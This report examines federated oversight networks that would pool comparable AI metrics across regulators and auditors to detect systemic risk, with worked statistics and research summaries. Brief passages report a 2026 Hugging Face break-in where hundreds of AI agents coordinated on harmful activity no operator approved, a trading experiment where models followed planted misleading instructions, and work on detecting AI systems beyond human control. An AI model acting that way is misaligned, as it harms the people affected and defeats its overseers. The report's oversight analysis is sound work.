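# Federated oversight networks for AI: pooling data across organisations to detect systemic risk

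## What a federated oversight network is and the argument for one

In a federated oversight network, several independent oversight bodies keep their own data and mandates but combine agreed measurements so that together they can monitor a whole sector. An oversight body here means any organisation that checks other organisations' AI systems or practices, such as a regulator, a public institute, an auditor or an independent evaluator. The idea is a response to systemic risk, the risk that many organisations fail together or cause one another to fail, doing more harm than the same failures would do separately. No complete network appears to exist for AI, although companies and governments have set up parts of one and researchers have proposed others.

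In an invented example, sixty hospitals use the same software to flag bleeding in head scans, and twelve oversight bodies watch five hospitals each. Each body receives an average of one report a month of a bleed that the software missed. The supplier then ships an update that doubles the rate of misses, so each body starts to receive about two reports a month. No body would find this remarkable, because if reports arrive independently at an average of one a month, two or more will arrive in about a quarter of all months by chance. But the total across the twelve bodies rises from about 12 a month to about 24, and chance would produce a total that high only about once in 57 years. Every body has read its reports and done its job, but the fault stays hidden because nobody adds up the counts.

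### How it differs from similar arrangements

Each body in a federated network stays answerable to whoever set it up, keeps its raw records, and shares only the figures that all members have agreed to measure in the same way. A single central regulator would hold all the records and legal powers, which is simpler, but a regulator can monitor only what falls within its remit. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommends that the FCA build AI tools to look for patterns across firms. It also points out that general-purpose AI tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight, because the FCA regulates particular financial activities and such tools may fall outside them.

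A shared database stores data, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor that data or give anyone a mandate to follow it up. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that civil-society groups already run several databases of AI incidents, filled from public channels. These could supply data to a federated network.

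In an industry club, the members are the companies that need overseeing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes one in which six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, exchange safety information under a voluntary agreement, so far only with one another.

A federated oversight network is different from federated learning, which is a technique for training one model on data that stay where they are. A company could use federated learning across its own customers' phones without any oversight body knowing. A federated oversight network produces findings about a sector and includes somebody responsible for receiving them. Its members might use federated learning to produce those findings, or something as simple as a spreadsheet.

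### Sharing, reporting and response

Information about AI safety moves through three channels, which people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum separates them as follows.

| Channel | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuing | Among many parties | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | Usually from company to authority | Lets the authority know what is happening and oversee it |
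| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust. Reporting starts when an event meets a set definition, and a law or an order usually requires it. Response is mainly the job of the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams, with outside help in serious cases.

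A federated network would get most of its data from the first two channels, which would pick up different events. Suppose a radiologist catches a bleed that the software missed. This near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, would probably fall below the threshold for a compulsory report. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits such events better, because broad reporting duties produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. The Forum speaks for AI developers, who have an interest in keeping compulsory reporting narrow. Still, if near misses do belong in voluntary sharing, a network that took in only formal reports would lose many of the small signals it is meant to combine.

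The Forum also warns that companies will share less if participating in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. A federated network would face this problem from the start because some of its members would be regulators. The members would have to decide in advance whether a regulator may act against a company based on information shared voluntarily through the network.

### Four premises

The case for building a network rests on four premises:

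1. Some risks show only in aggregate.
2. No single organisation or overseer holds the aggregate.
3. Pooled data would reveal the risk in time.
4. Someone would then act.

The argument depends on all four claims being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

**Some risks are visible only in aggregate.** This premise has wide support, though mostly from reasoning rather than measurement. Mills expects that shared reliance on similar models, datasets and infrastructure could give financial firms common points of failure, so that a change in one widely used model quickly affects many of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) quotes the review's warning that the effects "may not be visible within any one firm" until they have grown into industry-wide harm. It adds that oversight today is mainly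 retrospective and relies on information from the regulated firm itself, which is least able to see a pattern across its competitors.

Stein and colleagues point out that if many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, a bias in one system becomes a bias across the job market, while each employer sees only its own rejections. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies similar reasoning inside a single hospital. Staff who check AI-supported head scans one at a time cannot tell that the software does worse for a particular group of patients, so the framework adds a separate task of monitoring results across cases and over time. A federated network would extend that monitoring from one hospital to sixty. The argument would fail if organisations used AI systems so different that they shared no faults, or if every serious fault were large enough to notice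 where it occurred.

No single institution will see all the data relevant to detecting AI systems operating beyond human control, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such systems that included interviews with 14 practitioners. On security, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that when one organisation discovers a failure or an attack, others often do not hear of it until it happens to them, though it gives no count of how often this occurs.

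One objection is that the supplier may already hold the aggregate data. In the hospital example, the software company could count complaints from all sixty hospitals and spot the doubling before any overseer did. Bollinger and colleagues largely accept this. In their account, AI developers and cloud companies hold the most telling signals but have no obligation, and not always an incentive, to disclose them, while the bodies with a mandate to oversee AI often lack the information and technical capacity to do so. The narrower premise is that whoever holds the aggregate data has no duty to look for the risk and disclose it. If a law imposed that duty on suppliers and they obeyed it, the premise would no longer hold for faults that spread through a single supplier.

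**Pooled data would reveal the risk in time.** This looks like the least tested of the four. The hospital arithmetic works because twelve bodies count the same thing in the same month and know the normal rate. Real overseers rarely have those advantages. According to Bollinger and colleagues, common data formats and shared lists of warning signs do not exist at scale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that the catastrophes risk models try to anticipate have not happened, and that records of near misses, which might stand in for them, are poor. Without good records of near misses, nobody knows the normal rate.

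Speed is another difficulty. Gekker and colleagues note that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, and a fault that spread in hours would do so before a monthly count could reveal it. False alarms also increase with the number of things a network watches. If chance alone pushed a monthly count over its threshold once in 57 years, a network tracking 700 separate counts of that kind would have a false alarm about once a month. The argument for a network would fail if its figures arrived late, measured different things or raised too many false alarms, however many organisations contributed them.

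**Someone would act on the risks the network finds.** *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal modelled on the bank regulation that followed the 2008 crisis, treats finding a risk and acting on it as separate problems and argues that the second has received much less work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that a system for receiving reports does not by itself create the capacity to respond. Stein and colleagues cite some evidence from health care research, in which incident reporting worked best when hospitals linked it to standard corrective actions.

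Mehta's remedy is to assign each type of threat in advance to a working group with an agreed plan. Mehta suggests two US bodies as coordinators, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to compel AI incident reports or to take enforcement action based on them. Bollinger and colleagues deliberately leave response out of their design because they think a body that tried to do both monitoring and response would do neither well. Another institution would then have to respond. The premise fails if a warning reaches nobody with the authority, the staff and the will to use it. If twelve overseers all know about the faulty update but each assumes that another has called the supplier, they are no better off than if none of them had noticed.

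### Who has proposed what

Several groups called for parts of such a network in 2026. These are proposals, and the bodies they describe are not in operation.

The clearest request for a neutral party to handle the data came from the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report, where participants wanted a trusted third party, independent of both government and industry, to make information sharing easier. They cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an answer to companies' reluctance to give data directly to regulators. The paper also argues for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, like those that companies in sectors such as finance and energy already use to exchange warnings about threats. Some participants suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before a fix exists. Others wanted tiers of disclosure, in which general findings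 are shared widely and sensitive details go only to trusted technical bodies. These proposals are the considered opinion of a small group, and nobody has tried the arrangement with AI companies.

Gekker and colleagues also want an information-sharing centre or an equivalent. The industry, government and civil-society leaders they consulted ranked information and incident sharing second among AI security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could enlarge those companies' markets. Information sharing is not among the recommendations named in that disclosure, which makes this part of the paper somewhat more credible.

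The proposals disagree about who should host such a centre. *AI Integrity* (2026) would give the task to the US Department of Homeland Security. The US government's AI Action Plan also recommends a centre led by that department, but *AI Integrity* objects that the planned centre serves critical-infrastructure sectors that use AI and leaves out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A centre inside a security department would be less neutral than the party the workshop asked for, and companies that hesitate to give data to a regulator may well hesitate to give it to such a centre.

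In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center". The day that article appeared, the US government said it was launching a narrowly focused group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

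Two designs come closer to a federation. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers, to which governments, public AI safety institutes, universities and civil-society groups would all contribute. They think it could be launched now with philanthropic money, but concede that without legal powers of access it could not get the closed company data that contains the best evidence. Mehta briefly describes a public coordinator that would take structured reports from several licensed private regulators and combine them into sector-wide signals. This nearly matches the definition of a federated oversight network, but the scheme covers only AI that developers use inside their laboratories and leaves released products for a later phase.

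Most of these designs would probably miss the faulty update to the hospital software, because they concentrate on attacks, misuse and loss of control rather than on an ordinary product that works slightly less well than before. The proposals by Mills and by Stein and colleagues do cover ordinary products in everyday use, but Mills would have a single regulator take the lead, and Stein and colleagues would have governments do so.

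## Systemic risk: how acceptable deployments can add up to a sector-wide failure

Whether a risk shows only in aggregate depends partly on what counts as systemic, and finance and EU law use that word differently.

### Two definitions

In finance, a risk is systemic if it could stop the financial system as a whole from working, for example by leaving many banks unable to pay or lend at once. Mills notes that supervisors usually think of it in terms of financial stability and confidence. The cause can be anything from bad mortgages to a software fault. The same idea applies to other sectors, such as health care.

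The EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by what AI models can do. *Article 3* limits it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than a set amount of computation.

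A risk can be systemic in the financial sense but fall outside the Act's definition. Suppose most of a country's mortgage lenders use the same program, built only for credit scoring, and it underestimates the risk of lending to people with irregular incomes. In a recession, the lenders would all take heavy losses. The Act's definition leaves this risk out because the program is not a general-purpose model. The hospital software that misses bleeds falls outside the definition for the same reason.

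Suppose one of the most advanced models could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen. The Act's definition would probably cover this, since the danger comes from the model's capabilities and threatens public health. But the harm could occur without several organisations failing together. A network that adopted only the Act's definition would monitor this kind of risk but miss the kind the lenders pose.

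Harm can also be widespread without being systemic. Suppose a thousand shops each run a different chatbot, and each chatbot wrongly refuses an average of one refund a week. The total of about a thousand wrongful refusals a week may well deserve a regulator's attention. But if the errors are unrelated, that total will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100, and a regulator could learn most of what it needs by inspecting a sample of shops. Failures become systemic when something links them, which can happen in at least four ways.

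### A shared supplier or model

Many organisations buy the same model or build on the same cloud service. If the supplier ships a faulty update or has an outage, all of its customers fail at about the same time.

Each customer may have chosen sensibly. In 2021 the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed decision-makers who share a scoring rule. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the shared rule can look best to each of them and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because their mistakes coincide.

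Without a shared fault, many organisations would rarely fail at once. Suppose 20 organisations each have a serious AI failure in 1% of months. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* organisations fail in a given month is C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* organisations out of 20. Adding this up for *k* = 5 to 20 gives a chance of about 1.4 in a million that five or more fail in the same month, which is about once in 60,000 years.

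Now suppose that half of each organisation's risk comes from a component that all 20 use. Each month, the shared component has a 0.5% chance of failing, which would cause all 20 organisations to fail, and each organisation also has a 0.5% chance of failing on its own.

| | Independent failures | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each organisation's monthly failure rate | 1% | 0.9975% |
| Five or more fail in the same month | About 1.4 times in a million months | About once in 200 months |

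Large joint failures become more than 3,000 times as common, while an inspector who looked at any one organisation would see almost no difference.

Past failures might not reveal the problem either. The shared component has about a 55% chance of running for ten years without failing. If it does, each organisation would fail only half as often during that time as in the independent case, so the more dangerous sector would look safer. A network therefore needs data on what organisations depend on, such as indicators of supplier concentration, as well as on how often they fail.

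The example assumes the worst case, in which nobody has a backup and the fault hits everyone. Agents that use the same model also don't always behave identically. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), AI agents staked money based on disguised financial data. Among agents running the same model with the same prompt, average correlations were 0.81 to 0.98 for Claude Opus 5.5 but only about 0.44 to 0.51 for Kimi K3, which had far fewer pairs to compare.

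### Correlated errors between different models

Having organisations use different models may not prevent a sector-wide failure, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on the questions that both got wrong.

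| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Wrong answers that matched | 60% | 42% |
| Matches expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. A list of suppliers would have shown these as separate models.

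The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them. Computer programs allow a stricter test. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents using models from several companies write programs from a single specification for a missile-launch decision. The researchers then ran the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

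This problem isn't unique to AI. In a 1986 experiment, programs that people wrote from the same specification also failed together more often than chance predicted. Diversity still helped when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Using twelve models and 224 programming problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that a vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and under 30% when one model wrote all five.

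Overseers may be able to estimate how likely models are to fail together without access to the models themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well 38 models' answers to open-ended questions compressed together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Pairs of models with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after allowing for differences in ability and meaning.

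Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap reflects a flaw the models share. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But their method can hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated, because any question they all got wrong looked like a hard one. The correlation reappeared as they added a wider variety of models. They conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

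For an oversight body, this dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the risk. If the software in 20 hospitals misses the same rare type of bleed, patients suffer whether the cause is similar training data or a scan that any model would find hard. But switching some hospitals to a different model would help much more if the cause is similar training data.

Correlated judgments can also cause harm when nothing breaks down. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. All the employers were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it. In a fuller simulation, where employers made offers until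 they filled their vacancies, applicants got jobs they liked better when all the employers shared one model, because those who received offers had more of them to choose from.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions of a given type makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they think the practice is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 analysis that helped start the debate. Even if Hedden and Raghavan are right about exclusion, 20 organisations that share a model could still fail in the same month.

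### Contagion between interacting systems

Contagion can spread failures between connected systems even if they don't share a supplier or a weakness. One system makes an error, a second takes the error as input and acts on it, and that action changes what a third system observes. Something similar happens in banking, where a bank that defaults leaves its lenders with losses.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes one with up to 1,000 AI investors, in which optimistic beliefs spread from agent to agent until they produced self-fulfilling bubbles. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), advanced models that had been trading on an asset's underlying value switched to following price trends when they traded with trend-following agents. A company that tested such a model alone would have missed this change and approved the model.

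At least one case has occurred outside a simulation. Tieman and Markou point to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few of the agents refused. But all the agents were OpenAI's, so the case doesn't show how easily such behaviour would spread between different companies' systems. Existing studies can't fill that gap because, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, almost all those that record messages or coordination between trading agents cover only one firm or a simulated market.

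### Similar responses to the same signal

Systems can also cause trouble together without exchanging messages or making a mistake. When they respond to the same signal in the same way at the same moment, their combined action changes the conditions they are responding to. Mills gives the example of AI agents that manage people's savings. If enough customers used them, money could move continuously between providers as each agent looked for the best deal. A bank could be in serious difficulty if thousands of agents withdrew money on the same afternoon, even though each was doing its job. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that content-moderation systems could similarly converge on one mistaken view of what people may post.

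Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why adding more participants may not help. They separate each trader's action into a part that pushes the price towards an asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of the average across *N* traders is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

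The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not change. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. On those figures, any number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

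In the trading scenarios, more capable models behaved more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. This pattern still needs confirmation because it is based on only seven models.

Acting alike can help AI traders price an asset accurately when the signal they share is right. Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market, set the asset's true value themselves and measured how far the price strayed from it. The price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced random ones. They then gave every AI trader the same misleading commentary in each round, claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models obeyed planted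 instructions.

Other research suggests that AI agents are less inclined than people to follow a crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a test first run on financial professionals. The models relied on their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They also joined fewer cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and copy others. But agents that never copy one another can still act alike if they all interpret the same public signal in the same way.

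Nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. None of the research covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reports that no experiment has tested whether agents become more alike when markets are under stress, which is when it would matter most.

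### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology outages in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a systemic failure from a coincidence. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes problems within about a week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. They appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said there was "zero" indication of a link between the outages or of an attack.

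Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, blames several of the outages on companies rushing to patch security flaws found by AI agents and breaking things in the process. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe the same rush and report that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, and blamed it partly on a failure during a server upgrade.

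If the timing was a coincidence, the outages were widespread but not systemic. If the rush to patch made failures more likely everywhere, the outages were a common-cause failure, meaning that several organisations failed at once because they depended on the same model, supplier, data or practice. That shared practice would not appear in a list of shared suppliers. Even then, delays at one bank would fall far short of a systemic event in the financial sense. It is unclear whether the Act's definition would apply, because the damage would come from people's response to what AI models can do.

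A list of five outages in one week proves little by itself, because whether five is unusual depends on how many organisations could have made the news. To use invented figures, if 100 organisations each had a major outage once in five years on average, chance would produce five or more in the same week only about once in 380 years. With 1,000 organisations, chance would do so about one week in three.

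Other records would help to separate the two explanations.

| Data to compare | If it was a coincidence | If hurried patching was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly outages across a fixed list of organisations | Within the normal range | Above normal while the rush lasts |
| Time between the latest patch and the outage | Typical of any moment | Shorter than usual |
| Outages per thousand patches | About the same for rushed and ordinary patches | Higher for rushed patches |
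| Organisations that did not speed up their patching | As many outages as the others | Fewer outages than the others |

The comparison with "any moment" matters because an organisation that installs patches every day will always have installed one shortly before an outage. Most of these data are in each organisation's own maintenance records. Unless someone has compared them, the absence of a known link is only weak evidence that there was none.

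### The case for supervision across firms

Financial supervisors have powers to collect information from many firms, and Mills argues that they should look for risks that no individual firm can see. Mills points to shared suppliers, to automation, which lets harm spread between firms, and to complexity, which hides the build-up of risk. Firms that responded to the review said they depend on a core group of US-based models and a few large cloud companies. If one of those suppliers had an outage or a security breach, firms might not be able to protect themselves fully through their own controls.

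Mills therefore wants supervisors to monitor correlations between firms, map what those firms depend on, and stress-test how their systems behave together. The review also recommends that the authorities consider a joint plan for AI incidents that affect several firms, with agreed roles and rehearsals. Supervision of individual firms would remain the foundation, and human supervisors would still decide when to intervene. The FCA's board and executive will decide whether to adopt these recommendations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reports that a UK parliamentary committee has similarly asked for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

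The review's case is based mainly on what could happen. It doesn't identify a sector-wide failure that AI has already caused, which is a reason for caution about the size of the risk. But waiting for such a failure would be a poor test, because dangerous dependence can show no signs for years, as in the 20-organisation example.

Mills wants supervisors to use AI for some of this monitoring, but a supervisor that used a model similar to the banks' own could miss the errors that the banks have in common. Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers, and the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. To find the banks' shared errors, a supervisor would need to check a sample of cases against human judgments or known outcomes.

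## Governance metrics that can be compared and pooled

Overseers need governance metrics to monitor a sector for shared faults, correlated errors, contagion and similar responses. These metrics are recorded figures about how an organisation builds, checks or runs AI, or about what its systems did. Oversight bodies can combine the figures only if they mean the same thing everywhere. International efforts to collect them, in finance and under a G7 code of conduct, have not yet achieved that consistency.

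### Four kinds of metric

| Kind | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | What an organisation does to keep its AI safe | Share of planned audits completed |
| Outcome | What went wrong | Incidents per million uses |
| Exposure | Who depends on what | Number of hospitals using a given model |
| Precursor | What nearly went wrong | Missed bleeds that a radiologist caught in time |

Exposure metrics are best suited to detecting dependence on a shared supplier, because they can show the risk even in years when nothing fails. They could also help detect contagion, if they record which systems act on one another's output, and similar responses, if they record how many funds trade on the same model.

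To detect correlated errors between models from different companies, overseers need details of the cases, or the results of running every model on the same test cases. A list of suppliers or simple totals won't reveal these errors. If the software at each of two hospitals misses ten bleeds a month, the two systems may be missing the same kind of bleed or entirely different ones.

Outcome metrics can reflect any of the four mechanisms once it has done harm, but it is hard to tell from them which one was responsible. A jump in incidents at 30 banks on one day could come from a supplier's outage or from AI agents reacting to the same news. Precursor metrics offer similar information earlier. For example, withdrawal limits at three banks might each stop a rush by customers' AI agents before anyone loses money. The three records together would suggest that the agents respond alike.

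Process metrics are most useful for spotting shared practices, such as the hurried patching that may have contributed to the outages of November 2026. A count of patches installed without testing could have shown the rush while it was happening. However, an organisation can complete a process without being safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to score the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They measure what the companies wrote, so a company with careful engineers and a document that gives little detail would score badly. Stelling and colleagues caution that what companies write may not match what they do.

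### What makes figures addable

Contributors first have to define the event they are counting in the same way. If one hospital counts every bleed that the software missed and another counts only those that harmed a patient, the sum has no clear meaning. Legal definitions of an AI incident differ, and even in aviation, counts of close encounters between aircraft near Washington have conflicted.

To pool incident rates, the network needs each company's counts of incidents and uses, not just its rate. If company A has 20 incidents in 10 million uses and company B has 20 in 1 million, their rates are 2 and 20 per million. Those rates average 11, but the true combined rate is 40 incidents in 11 million uses, or about 3.6 per million. Companies also need to count uses in the same way. With AI agents, one request to book a trip might trigger 50 calls to a model, so a company that counted calls would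 appear 50 times safer than an identical company that counted requests.

The figures must cover the same period, and contributors must agree on which date to record. If a faulty update causes errors in March, some hospitals may record them under March and others under May, when they discovered them. The pooled figures would then show two small rises instead of one sharp rise.

Double counting is a particular danger in a federated network because its members' remits can overlap. If an AI system misses a bleed, the hospital, the software supplier and a regulator might each report it. A common reference number for each event would let the network remove duplicates. The network also needs to count a faulty update that affects 40 hospitals both as one incident and as 40, to record the number of causes and the extent of the damage.

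Finally, the network needs to know how hard each contributor looks for incidents. Without that, its figures can rank organisations in the wrong order.

### Why the safer organisation may report more incidents

Suppose two hospitals each put 10,000 scans a year through the same kind of software.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the software missed | 20 | 40 |
| Share of those misses the hospital finds | 90% | 25% |
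| Misses reported | 18 | 10 |

Hospital A has half as many misses as Hospital B but reports nearly twice as many, because a second radiologist re-reads its scans. Hospital B usually learns of a miss only when a patient comes back. Ranking the hospitals by fewest reported incidents would put B first and give A a reason to stop re-reading scans.

Dividing the number of misses each hospital reports by the share it finds would recover the true totals of 20 and 40. Neither hospital knows that share, but an outsider could estimate it by re-reading a random sample of scans. In 1,000 of B's scans, an outsider would expect to find four misses, one of which B had reported. Four is too few for a precise estimate, because the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 102. Pooling also helps here, because re-reading 1,000 scans at each of 60 similar hospitals would turn up about 240 misses.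 That would be enough for a good estimate of the sector's average, but not of each hospital's own record.

For a network tracking trends, changes in how hard hospitals look for misses matter more than differences in effort between hospitals. If every hospital keeps looking as hard as before, reports will double when misses double. But if hospitals go from finding 45% of misses to finding 90%, reports will double even though the software is no worse. The network should therefore collect a measure of effort, such as the share of scans that someone re-reads, alongside the count of misses.

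### What pooling can detect

Suppose incidents occur independently at an average rate of 0.01 per organisation per month. One organisation would then expect an incident about every eight years, or about every four if the rate doubled, and would need decades of records to notice the change. Forty organisations would together expect 4.8 incidents a year, or 9.6 if the rate doubled.

Under these assumptions, the number of incidents in a year follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is:

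e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

Adding this up for every *k* at or above a chosen threshold gives the chance that an alarm set there will sound.

| Organisations | Expected incidents a year | After the rate doubles | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching the doubling in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1 | 11% | 21% |
| 40 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 8 | 11% | 74% |
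| 40 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 10 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 100 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 2.1% | 82% |

At the same rate of false alarms, 40 organisations are more than three times as likely as one to catch the doubling. But even 40 have to choose between frequent false alarms and missing half of the real changes. An alarm set at ten would sound falsely about once in 40 years and catch the doubling about half the time. If the higher rate lasted two years, the alarm would have about a three in four chance of sounding at least once. Recruiting more organisations would also improve the chance of detection, without having to wait a second year.

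The calculation is less reliable when incidents are not independent, and these are the incidents a network exists to find. Suppose half of each organisation's risk comes from a component that all 40 share. The component fails in about 6% of years, causing 40 incidents at once and setting off the alarm. In the other years, the organisations expect a total of 2.4 incidents. If their separate risks doubled, they would expect 4.8, and the alarm would sound in only 2.5% of those years. A network that counted causes separately from affected organisations could set a lower threshold for ordinary years and treat the component's failure as a single event.

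### Rare, severe events

If severe incidents are 100 times rarer than those in the example, 40 organisations would expect one about every 21 years, or one about every ten years if the rate doubled. To reach the 4.8 a year that gave the alarm even odds, the network would need 4,000 organisations. Some sectors have that many, but Stelling and colleagues found only 12 companies with published frontier safety frameworks to assess. For the most capable models, recruiting more organisations would not produce a useful count of severe incidents.

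A network could count near misses instead. If there were about 100 near misses for every severe incident, 40 organisations would expect nearly five near misses a year, and the earlier arithmetic would apply again. This works only if near misses and severe incidents have the same causes and the ratio between them stays steady.

The ratio of near misses to harms can change without anyone noticing. Suppose radiologists catch 99 of every 100 bleeds that the software misses. If they come to trust the software more and catch only 98, the number of patients harmed doubles, while the number of near misses falls slightly. Anyone watching only near misses would think safety had improved. The network would need to test the safeguard directly, for instance by having hospitals slip scans with known bleeds into the radiologists' ordinary work.

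Overseers can also plan for disruptions using exposure metrics, such as the number of hospitals that would lose their scan-reading software if a particular supplier failed. A severe incident deserves its own investigation, because a statistical pattern could take a century to emerge.

### How financial authorities track dependence on AI

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators of AI adoption and of risks such as cyberattacks and fraud, with the most detail on dependence on outside suppliers. The proposals are not binding, and national authorities can choose among them.

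| Question | Some of the proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Criticality: would losing the service seriously damage a firm? | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical AI applications that come from outside suppliers |
| Concentration: do many firms rely on the same few suppliers? | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group; suppliers' market shares |
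| Substitutability: could firms switch? | Time and cost of switching; number of competing suppliers; relative price and performance |
| Systemic importance: how much of the sector would suffer? | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI; their share of the sector's assets |

The FSB stresses that these conditions are dangerous in combination. If 30 of 40 banks use one company's chatbot to draft emails, the market is concentrated but an outage is only a nuisance. If 25 of them use one model to block fraudulent payments and would need nine months to replace it, an outage could be a systemic event.

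Substitutability is also hard to judge from inside one firm. Each of those 25 banks might report that it could switch to a backup supplier within a day, but if they all named the same backup, it might not be able to take them all at once. An authority would discover this only by comparing the 25 answers.

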